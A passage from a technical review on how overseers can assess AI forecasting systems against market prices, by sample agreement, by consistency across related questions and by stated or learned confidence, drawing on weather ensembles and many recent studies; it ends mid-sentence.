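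Distance from the training cutoff matters most for models that cannot search. In August 2025, *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 64 live markets that closed within eleven days of the forecast. With search, the system had a Brier score of 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price. Without search, it scored 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%. The short time to resolution did not help because the system's knowledge was out of date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* accounts for outdated knowledge by comparing each model with the market price on the model's cutoff date, when both reflected information up to the same day.

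A model can also have later information than traders did, if its training data extends past the forecast date. This may have happened in *TimeSeek*, which kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among its models, but included some that had opened long before. A market that lasted 337 days and closed in January 2026 would have opened around February 2025. Training data up to October would cover about eight months of events that traders could not have known about at the opening. This would help the models most just after opening, where they did best, and could explain GPT-5.2's skill score of +0.125 at that point without search. The problem would mainly affect longer markets, and half lasted 89 days or less.

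### An early attempt to choose when to forecast

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried having an AI system forecast only under conditions that favoured it. The system combined versions of GPT-4 with a news search. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question, and compared its probability with the human crowd's on the same date.

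They spaced these dates according to each question's scheduled close, not the date it actually resolved. A question such as whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 2023 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so choosing dates by the actual resolution would have leaked information about the outcome. Until a question resolves, an overseer also knows only its scheduled close.

Halawi and colleagues found three conditions in which the system did best compared with the crowd. They identified these conditions on an earlier set of questions, which they had also used to tune the system, and then applied them to the test questions. The last column of the table shows the system's skill score against the crowd, calculated from the two Brier scores.

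| Condition for forecasting | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | −0.20 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | +0.01 |
| First three dates only | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 | −0.15 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 | −0.22 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | +0.03 |

The system beat the crowd under only one condition taken alone, when the crowd was uncertain. On the tuning questions that met this condition, the system scored 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246, a skill score of 0.19, but on the test questions the skill score fell to 0.01. When all three conditions held together, the system led by more than 1.5 standard errors. That is suggestive at best, and the researchers warn that their standard errors are probably too small.

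The conditions also selected the questions on which the system's own error was highest. Its score of 0.240 under all three is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, so it beat the crowd there mainly because the crowd knew so little. By contrast, requiring five articles slightly lowered the system's error but lowered the crowd's error more, so it selected easier questions without selecting ones where the system did better relative to the crowd.

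Newer systems can match a market without such conditions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents built on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They set every question at 1 July 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs. They scored forecasts on the index that ForecastBench also uses, where always saying 50% scores 50. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, six agents with search scored between 1.8 points below the market price and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below the price. Deferring to the price from the halfway point of a market's life would have suited every model in *TimeSeek*, but that rule may be out of date for these agents. The 54 questions can't show at which stage of a market's life the agents do best, because they were all asked on a single date.

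Search still sometimes makes forecasts less accurate. Across the 287 questions in the new benchmark, search brought the models' average error from above 0.25 to below it on 41 questions, but pushed the error from below 0.25 to above it on 11 others, seven of which concerned finance. In the cases that Wang and colleagues traced, several models had relied on a specific but unofficial report rather than a newer official statement.

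The choice of markets can make this kind of comparison too favourable to AI. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays old Polymarket questions and lets models read only Reddit posts from before the forecast date. It scores each forecast against the market price at that moment, which is a fair baseline. But according to Wang and colleagues, *Hindcast* includes only markets where the Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model that just followed the posts would do well on those markets.

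### Forecasts weeks and years ahead

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined horizon in the sense of time to resolution, but it compared two AI methods, not an AI with a market. In LEAP, a language model reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports each outcome. A formula based on Bayes' rule then combines these judgements with a prior (a starting estimate, such as a base rate). The other method puts all the same evidence into one prompt and asks the model for a forecast.

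LEAP's advantage grew with the horizon. Its lead on the benchmark's main score rose from 6.8 points on questions 7 days from resolution to 11.9 points on questions 60 days from resolution. Over the same horizons, its lead on overconfidence, the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 13.3 to 23.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to evidence becoming more indirect as the horizon lengthens, while the single-prompt forecasts remain just as firm. However, each horizon has different questions, and a growing gap between two methods doesn't show how quickly either one gets worse.

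Much of LEAP's advantage over the single prompt came from the prior. Without it, LEAP's main score fell slightly below the single prompt's. When the researchers gave the single prompt the same prior, its Brier score improved from 0.269 to 0.251, compared with 0.206 for full LEAP. This is direct evidence that a starting estimate helps, at least on their questions.

Overconfidence at long horizons seems to conflict with the *AIA Forecaster* team's finding that language models hedge towards 50%. Both could be true if a model's confidence changes too little as the outcome approaches, leaving it too sure two months ahead and too cautious two days ahead. Halawi and colleagues saw signs of this late caution. Their system improved more slowly than the crowd as questions neared resolution, and they suspected that it kept hedging after the evidence was decisive. If this pattern is general, an overseer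 should trust a stated probability of 85% less when the outcome is further away.

Few forecasting records span several years, even for humans. In July 2024, superforecasters answered a set of ForecastBench questions that included 90 market questions, only 57 of which had resolved two years later. Dominus calculates that on those 57, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a skill score of 0.17. That is a good result for forecasts up to two years ahead, but it mixes questions that resolved within weeks with others that took much longer, and it leaves out the 33 that were still unresolved. AI records are even shorter, since *TimeSeek*'s longest market lasted less than a year and systems as capable as those of late 2026 have existed for only a few months.

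Market prices are also a weaker baseline for questions that take years to resolve, because traders have to lock up their money. Suppose interest rates are 5% and an event has a 5% chance of happening within five years. A contract that pays $1 at the end of that period if the event hasn't happened has an expected payout of 95 cents, which is worth only about 74 cents today. Traders gain nothing by paying more than that, so the implied probability of the event can stay as high as 26%. A forecaster who says 5% would have an expected skill score of about 0.48 against that price, merely because the price is discounted for interest and the forecast isn't.

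*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests this mechanism with language models as simulated traders, who receive the same amount of information at every horizon. Paying interest on their positions removed about 83% of horizon's effect on price accuracy. It also raised participation from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% in a short-horizon market. Real traders may respond differently, but the result suggests that beating a long-dated market price is weak evidence of an AI's foresight.

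### Whether an AI adds anything to the price

Tournament records already suggested that some AI systems largely repeat the prices they are shown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions when its prompt included the price. Vaticinus Research, which builds its own forecasting systems, makes the strongest version of this criticism in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026).

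The researchers fitted two statistical models to resolved ForecastBench questions, one predicting the outcome from the market price alone and the other from the price and an AI's forecast together. The improvement in fit measures what the AI adds. It is expressed in nats, the unit of the logarithmic score, where a gain of 0.01 corresponds to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 1%, such as from 50% to 50.5%. Adding any second input improves the fit by chance, on average by 1/(2N) for N questions, so they subtracted that amount.

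Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, ForecastBench's own selection of models added an average of 0.0012 nats, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round with human forecasts. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.004 to 0.177.

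Excess error alone can't reveal this problem. If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error from each forecaster's error leaves their ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the best of 130 AI entries was a version of GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt. It added nothing to that price, which scored better on its own than all 130 entries.

These results concern language models with little or no ability to do research. The systems that outside teams entered, many of which search the web, added more on average (0.0040 nats), but that advantage almost disappears if one leaves out the best round. The *AIA Forecaster* team ran a more direct test on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the price alone scored 0.096:

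| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The system did worse than the market price without search, even when it was shown the price. With search, it beat the price without seeing it, so it must have found information that the price did not reflect. The sample is small. The questions had also already resolved, so the search results may have leaked some outcomes, though the team estimates that only about 1.65% of results contained later information.

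Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, reach a more favourable conclusion even for models without search. Let g be the market price, f the AI's forecast and y the outcome. If one adjusts the price by a fixed fraction of the AI's disagreement with it, the largest possible reduction in the expected Brier score is

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²].

This is above zero whenever the disagreement is related to the market's error, even if the AI is less accurate than the market. Suppose the market price is 60% and the AI's forecast is 40% for every event in a group, and half the events happen. The AI is as far off as the market, but moving the price halfway towards the AI's forecast gives 50%, which removes the error and lowers the Brier score by 0.01.

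Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical method. The best model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still reduced the error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but its confidence interval included zero.

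The gain was smaller where more people had already contributed. It was 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate check across markets and crowds, it fell from 0.0020 in the quarter with the lowest participation to 0.0002 in the quarter with the highest. This result fits the early advantage in *TimeSeek*, and participation is visible before the outcome. Participation doesn't fully explain why Vaticinus found so little, since ForecastBench also includes less busy platforms. Some of the difference may be because Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and recalibrated the result, while Vaticinus tested one model at a time.

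Seeing the existing forecast roughly halved what the models added, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. Vaticinus found no such loss, but its models added almost nothing to begin with. Instructions may also matter. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on which words companies will use in earnings calls, reports better calibration when the prompt told models to treat the price as a baseline to evaluate. An overseer who wants a single accurate number from a system like AIA's should therefore let it see the price, but one who already has the price and wants a second opinion should get the AI's forecast before the AI sees it.

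## Outcome studies of agreement between samples, models and related questions

Without a market price for comparison, an overseer can still check whether an AI's forecasts agree with one another, with other models' forecasts and with its answers to related questions. How well agreement predicts accuracy depends on why forecasts differ.

### What dispersion measures

Suppose an event has true probability p and the AI forecasts it n times. Write each forecast as

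x_i = p + b + e_i,

where b is a bias that all the forecasts share and e_i is noise that varies from one forecast to the next and averages zero. The bias might come from a misleading article that every run finds, or from a misconception the model absorbed in training. If the noise is independent and has variance σ², the average of the n forecasts has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) + b² + σ²/n.

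Subtracting one forecast from another cancels both p and b, so the spread of the forecasts depends only on the noise. An overseer can use the spread to estimate σ², but not to learn anything about b.

For example, ten samples might all fall between 0.70 and 0.72 when the true probability is 0.40. The standard error of their average is only about 0.002, yet the average is 31 percentage points too high. Its expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.31² = 0.336, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. A thousand more samples would barely change that score.

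*Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides forecast error into bias and noise in the same way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides language models' forecast error in a related way and notes that the make-up of the error can matter even when overall scores are similar.

Noise seems to be a small part of a current system's Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The forecaster scored 0.152, and combining ten runs lowered the score by 6.6%, or about 0.010. If the combination was a plain average, the model above implies a standard deviation between runs of about 10 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the noise, so nearly all of the remaining score was irreducible uncertainty and bias.

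Dispersion between runs can still predict error across many questions. Runs may vary more where evidence is thin, and thin evidence may also increase the bias. Runs may also vary more on events that nobody can predict well. In that case, base-rate forecasts would also do badly on those questions, and close agreement would only identify the easy ones.

Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of σ² but shrinks σ²/n, the only part of the error that σ² affects directly. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, prove a version of this for classifiers that share a source of error. They show that the most disagreement can add to the average's information about mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In their simulations, where mistakes were wrong labels, checking the 10% of cases with the most disagreement caught a share of the mistakes that was 13 to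 65 percentage points lower than checking the cases where the averaged probability was closest to 50%. Closeness to 50% would not identify bad probability forecasts either, because for these it mostly reflects irreducible uncertainty.

Unanimity can also come entirely from bias. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) analyzes a theoretical case in which three language models with a shared optimistic bias each label stocks "buy" or "sell". As the bias grows, all three label almost every stock "buy", and their unanimous labels are right only as often as stocks rise. The proof holds for any correlation between the models' noise, but it doesn't show how biased real models are.

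*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured how much error can go undetected when answers agree. Chen and Li built 1,000 small problems with exactly known probabilities and asked for each probability in two ways, directly and as a choice between two options. In one problem the true probability was 69.4%, and a commercial service called Jev answered 84% and 97%. Because these answers differ by 13 points, their average error must be at least 6.5 points, but it was actually 21 points.

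Across the four systems tested, half the gap between answers accounted for 11% to 52% of the average error. Kev, a small open model, had the closest agreement, with answers 6 points apart on average, but its average error was 29 points. Jev's answers were 19 points apart, and its average error was also 19 points. An overseer who chose between the two by agreement would have picked the less accurate one.

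### Seven AI advisors and 928 outcomes

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is the most direct outcome study of agreement among AI forecasts. It examined forecasts that the investment research platform iPulse AI issued in four batches between April and July 2026. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models represented seven investment perspectives, such as one that looks for accounting risks. From each perspective, the models predicted an asset's percentage return over about three months. The study covers 232 assets, mostly shares, with one outcome per asset in each batch, for a total of 928 outcomes.

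Ramdowar averaged the seven predictions and measured disagreement by their standard deviation. The baseline was "no change", a predicted return of zero. The table divides the outcomes into quarters by disagreement and gives average absolute errors in percentage points. The second column gives the size of price movement expected from each asset's past volatility.

| Disagreement | Movement suggested by past volatility | AI's error | "No change" error | Excess error |
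|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 14.31 | 10.31 | 9.89 | +0.41 |
| Second quarter | 16.91 | 13.14 | 13.09 | +0.05 |
| Third quarter | 21.21 | 16.10 | 15.81 | +0.29 |
| Highest quarter | 30.03 | 21.05 | 21.15 | −0.10 |

Disagreement was higher for volatile assets than for calm ones, but it did not clearly identify the worse forecasts. The AI's error doubled from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, while the error of a "no change" forecast rose by slightly more. The difference in excess error between the highest and lowest quarters was −0.52 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.69.

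An overseer could have identified the calm assets without the AI. Accepting forecasts for the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility gave an average error of 7.97 points, against 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. A forecast of "no change" had an average error of 8.00 on those low-volatility assets, so the AI added almost nothing there either. Without the earliest batch, the two selection rules performed practically equally.

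Ramdowar tried to correct for difficulty by dividing disagreement by volatility. Accepting only the quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratio gave an error of 18.45 points, worse than the 15.15 from accepting all of them. A volatile asset can have a low ratio simply because its disagreement is divided by a large number.

Agreement about direction appeared more useful, but only when the predictions were averaged. When at least six of the seven perspectives agreed on whether the price would rise, fall or stay flat, the average prediction had the right direction 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% otherwise. When fewer agreed, a few large predictions could outweigh the majority in the average. Following the majority instead gave the right direction 54.3% of the time in that group, which removed the benefit of agreement.

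The study has serious limits. It covers one platform, and Ramdowar founded the company that develops it. The four forecast periods overlap, so one market movement can affect several of them, and Ramdowar chose the analyses after an initial look at the data. All the configurations used Gemini, so the study doesn't test agreement among models from different developers.

The similarity to "no change" also arises partly because the AI's predictions were small. If the AI predicts a return of 3%, its error can differ from that of "no change" by at most 3 points. The median prediction was 3.2 points in size, while actual returns ranged from −52% to +206%. The predictions also had almost no correlation with the outcomes (0.027), and a system with so little skill makes few good forecasts that any feature could identify. The study is therefore good evidence that difficulty alone can make agreement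 appear to predict accuracy, but weak evidence about whether agreement would identify the better forecasts of a skilled system.

### Weather forecasting, where spread does predict error

Weather services have studied the same question for decades. They run a forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences in the atmosphere can grow large within days. Forecasters use the spread of this ensemble of runs as a measure of uncertainty.

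In a perfect ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more run. The ensemble's variance should then match the squared error of its average, after a small correction for the number of runs. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, tests this with the ratio

√((M + 1)/M) × spread / error of the ensemble average,

where M is the number of runs. The ratio should be about 1, and a lower value suggests that the runs agree too closely. As *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) points out, this reading assumes that the average bias is negligible, a condition that users often overlook. The weather version of the test thus assumes away the same term, b, that dispersion among AI forecasts cannot measure.

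Real ensembles come fairly close to the ideal. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined forecasts several weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The relationship between spread and error differed significantly from that of a perfect ensemble of the same size in only about 15% of the area.

*Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) explains that the correlation between spread and the error of individual forecasts must stay below 1, because even a perfect ensemble predicts only the typical error. Suppose temperature errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree on half of all days and 3 degrees on the other half. Even if the ensemble's spread is exactly right each day, the correlation between spread and the size of the error is only about 0.5.

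Estimating the spread from only a few runs weakens the relationship further, because the estimate is poor. In the same example, a regression of squared error on the measured variance should have a slope of 1, but the slope falls to roughly two thirds with ten runs and roughly one third with three. An overseer who asks an AI the same question three times would face a similar problem.

*Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, a summary of earlier research, reports a statistically significant relationship between an ensemble's spread and its error, but only a tiny improvement in forecasts from using it. The ensemble's average was far more useful than its spread at every forecast range.

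The weather example also shows how dispersion can identify where a forecast improves most on a baseline, as well as which cases are easy. Suppose the baseline, the seasonal average temperature, has a mean squared error of 16 on both low-spread and high-spread days. The forecast's error is 1 on low-spread days and 9 on high-spread days, so its excess error is −15 and −7. It therefore improves more on the baseline when spread is low. In Ramdowar's data, the baseline's error fell along with the AI's when disagreement was low, so low disagreement did not identify cases where the AI had a greater advantage.

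The spread of a language model's answers has no comparable link to the uncertainty of an event. The answers vary mainly because the model picks words with some randomness and its searches return different results. When each answer is a probability, the outcome (0 or 1) can't behave like one more answer, so the argument for a perfect ensemble does not apply.

### Economists and panels of different models

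Economists have long measured uncertainty by how much professional forecasters disagree. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), as summarised by Ramdowar, showed in a formal model that disagreement leaves out some of the uncertainty from future shocks that affect everyone. If ten economists all forecast growth of about 2% and a pandemic then begins, all ten will be wrong by nearly the same amount. Such a shock differs from bias because nobody could have known about it, but neither shows up as disagreement. Glas (2020), also cited by Ramdowar, found that the link between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the setting and on how researchers measure both.

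Disagreement can still be informative after a shock has begun. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, cite evidence that economic shocks widen the spread of forecasts, because experts interpret the shocks differently, and that errors then grow. They also describe a shared bias in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who tend to adjust their forecasts only after the economy has turned. Just before they adjust, their forecasts could be close together and wrong in the same direction.

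A panel of AI models from different developers may do better than repeated runs of one model, since the models' biases can differ. The spread of their forecasts then reflects the part of the bias that varies between models, but not the part they all share. How much the bias varies depends on the task. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models made largely overlapping forecasts for the matches of a football tournament. Averaging the forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the average model. This improvement always equals the variance among the models' forecasts, so the models typically differed by only about four percentage points per outcome.

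Those models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, better than the 0.667 earned by giving win, draw and loss equal chances. In a comparison just before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498. The models agreed because they shared information that was mostly right, but an overseer who saw only their agreement could not have told this from shared error.

Models can also disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with the event being forecast. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven models from different developers to score 1,946 company earnings calls for qualities such as optimism and clarity. About a third of the variation in scores came from stable differences between models, with some consistently scoring higher than others. Disagreement between the models about a call did not predict stock analysts' later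 disagreement or their forecast errors. The models were rating texts rather than forecasting, but forecasts could differ in the same way if one model habitually gives higher probabilities than another. Correcting each model's forecasts for its usual deviation from the group before measuring disagreement would remove that part.

### Consistency across related questions

Repeated answers to one question share its bias, but answers to a related question may have a different one. Suppose an AI forecasts an event and, separately, the opposite of that event, with biases b₁ and b₂. Leaving noise aside, the two forecasts add up to

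(p + b₁) + (1 − p + b₂) = 1 + b₁ + b₂.

If an AI's probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%, they contain a bias that repeated sampling would miss. For example, if an event's true probability is 40% and the AI gives 71% to the event and 55% to its opposite, the total of 126% reveals an error. If it gives 71% and 29% instead, the biases cancel and the check does not detect them.

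Paleka and colleagues compiled ten such checks and measured violations by the profit they would allow. They treat the forecasts as prices from a market maker who pays a trader for moving prices towards the outcome. Moving the probability of what actually happens from q to q′ earns ln q′ − ln q, which is a loss if q′ is lower. If the AI gives F to an event and G to its opposite, a trader who moves both to consistent values can guarantee a profit of

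−2 ln( √(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G) ).

In the earlier election example, the model gives 50% to one candidate and 70% to anybody else. The trader moves these to 39.6% and 60.4%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 0.234 on the first question and gains 0.277 on the second. If the candidate loses, the trader gains 0.190 on the first and loses 0.147 on the second. The profit is 0.043 either way. The profit would be zero if the model's forecasts added up to 100%.

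The measure is stricter when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more than 100% and allow a profit of 0.010, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a violation. Forecasts of 1% and 89% are also ten points off, but they allow a profit of 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues then compared average violations with average Brier scores for forecasters built on eight models from 2024, with different prompts. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive value means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

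| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

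These correlations are across forecasters, so they could help an overseer choose between systems. They don't show that one system's inconsistent forecasts are worse than its consistent ones. Stronger models may simply be more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not far below the correlations for all ten checks together.

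Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

Related questions need to go into separate conversations, because a model that sees its earlier answers can make later ones fit them, which hides the inconsistency an overseer is looking for. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations frequently broke basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly consistent within one dialogue, where they could see their earlier answers. Seeing earlier answers may also explain why most models did very well on the two checks in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compare the probabilities a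 model gives to the possible outcomes of a single event.

Fairly recent systems can still give very inconsistent forecasts when they answer related questions separately. Yuan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that answered each question independently, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

### Whether inconsistency identifies the worse answers

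Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested consistency question by question. Each problem gives the model some records and asks for a probability that follows exactly from them. In one, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge how careful each source is from its past accuracy. Potash asked separately for the chance of closure, the chance that one source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The answers should satisfy

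P(closure) = P(careful) × P(closure if careful) + P(careless) × P(closure if careless).

The correct values satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. If the two sides differ when a model's own answers are substituted for these values, the answers are inconsistent, and an overseer could measure the gap without knowing the correct values.

In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and the average error on the most inconsistent problems was 2.2 to 4.8 times that on the consistent ones. Potash measured error as distance from the true probability, so irreducible uncertainty can't explain the result, which makes it better evidence than a correlation with Brier scores would be.

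Part of the relationship is unavoidable, as Potash notes, because two answers can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. Another part may come from mixing problems that stated every number and needed only calculation with problems that used words such as "usually". Averaged over the models, errors were more than seven times as large on the second kind, and inconsistencies were generally larger too. An overseer can tell the two kinds apart without a consistency check, so it would be more useful to test whether inconsistency predicts error within each kind.

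Potash also posed some problems in three wordings to separate noise from persistent inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, and their inconsistencies varied by similar amounts from one wording to another. GLM's inconsistencies scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's scattered around values other than zero, so some would remain however many answers an overseer averaged.

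The check finds fewer inconsistencies in the best models. Among 130 comparisons per model, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large inconsistencies and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, compared with 32 for the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was only about a third lower than Haiku's, so passing the check rules out few errors for a strong model.

For each system, Chen and Li kept the half of their constructed problems on which its two answers were closest, and compared the penalty for acting on those answers with the penalty for acting on a random half. Selecting by agreement did better than random selection for two of the four systems, and it also did better than selecting by the system's confidence for only one of those two, Jev. When a wrong answer was penalized 1 and declining was penalized 0.10, all of these selections led to a higher penalty than declining every problem.

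When a check finds an inconsistency, it doesn't show which answer to change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one forecast must be wrong, because the second event implies the first. Setting both to 45% improves both if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct. In Potash's test, the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's large inconsistencies but only 28% of Haiku's.

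Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on each question and its related questions, and then revise the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.8% for moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values and 6.6% for combining ten runs. When the trained model wasn't given the written reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%. This drop suggests that most of the improvement depends on the reasons behind the conflicting forecasts, though some may come from training on outcomes rather than from consistency.

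## Experiments on stated confidence and learned estimates of error

An overseer can get a stated confidence by asking the model for it, without the extra queries that repeated samples and related questions require. For a forecast, the confidence is a second number given alongside the probability. A model might give a coup a 5% chance but state a confidence of only 0.4 in that estimate because it knows little about the country.

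A single outcome can't show whether such a confidence was justified. If no coup happens, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 either way. Researchers therefore use many questions to check whether forecasts with higher confidence have smaller errors. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions.

### Confidence in World Cup forecasts

*LLM-SoccerArena*, the football benchmark from July 2026, recorded forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast every match at three different times, with and without web search, and with two prompts. Each of the resulting 8,736 forecasts gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the forecast as a whole.

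A confidence of 0.7 may be high for one model and low for another, so the researchers ranked confidence separately for each combination of model, search setting and prompt. The average Brier score fell from 0.620 in the lowest-ranked group to 0.423 in the highest. (With three possible outcomes, a forecast that gives each the same probability scores 0.667.) The share of forecasts whose most probable outcome happened rose from 49.8% to 73.1%.

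Other visible features made much less difference. Access to web search improved the average score of forecasts made a day before kick-off from 0.535 to 0.512. Models with access used it for 84.5% of these forecasts, though one used it for only 48.4%. How far ahead the forecast was made mattered even less. With search available, forecasts made a day before the match scored 0.0054 better than those made when that stage of the tournament opened, and forecasts made two hours before kick-off scored another 0.0021 better. Without search, timing hardly affected the scores.

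The models also answered longer-range questions before the tournament. They picked the right group winner 91.1% of the time, but only 5 of 28 forecasts named Spain, the eventual champion. Each group had four teams, often with a clear favourite, while any of 48 teams could become champion. The type of question was therefore a better guide to accuracy than the date of the forecast.

Confidence may have done well for a similar reason, because some matches are more lopsided than others. Suppose the true chances of the three outcomes are 73%, 17% and 10% in one match, and 50%, 27% and 23% in another. A forecaster who knew these chances would have expected scores of

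1 − (0.73² + 0.17² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.43 and 1 − (0.50² + 0.27² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.62.

These are almost exactly the scores of the most and least confident groups. Differences between the matches could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the forecasts were equally good in both groups. An overseer can already see from the three probabilities how strong a favourite the forecast implies, and the researchers did not test whether confidence adds any information beyond that.

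### A small model that learns how uncertain a forecast is

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues found stated confidence much less useful. They tested it as a secondary part of a study on making models' forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. For that study they trained the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a language model with only a billion parameters, which reads a question and another model's forecast, then estimates a corrected probability and how uncertain that probability is. It doesn't need access to the other model's internals, so it also works with commercial services.

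The dataset contained 11,355 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, mostly about politics and economics. The calibrator was trained on questions that resolved before April 2025. The 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested.

The calibrator treats the event's probability p as uncertain and describes it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its mean and variance are

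mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)).

The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures the calibrator's uncertainty about it. In practice, Dai and colleagues used a mixture of five such curves, which can also represent probability concentrated around more than one value.

The calibrator can learn the curve's mean from outcomes, but not its width. For example, the narrow curve Beta(30, 20) and the wide curve Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they fit any single outcome equally well. Adding questions doesn't help if each has only one outcome. If the same unknown p governed two separate events, the chance that both happened would be mean² + variance, which is 0.365 for the narrow curve and 0.40 for the wide one. Many such pairs would reveal the width, but an event such as a particular election happens only once.

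Dai and colleagues therefore added human forecasts to the training. For Metaculus questions, the calibrator learned to match the spread of individual forecasters' probabilities. For Polymarket questions, it learned to match the spread of a market's price over time, because Polymarket publishes only prices.

A test on 30,000 artificial questions with known true curves illustrated the benefit of adding human forecasts to the training data. For one group of questions, the true curve was Beta(50, 10). A model trained on outcomes alone learned Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has roughly the right mean but is far too wide. With simulated human forecasts added, it learned Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, the simulated forecasts were random draws from the true curve, so they gave the model direct information about it, whereas real forecasters may agree closely and all be wrong.

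Dai and colleagues ranked the forecasts on the real test questions by each measure of uncertainty and plotted the average Brier score along each ranking. Forecasts with higher stated confidence did not generally have lower error. The variance across repeated samples predicted error better, though it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts. The calibrator's variance tracked error most consistently.

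Part of the calibrator's advantage is built into its formula. For a single Beta curve with mean m, the variance equals

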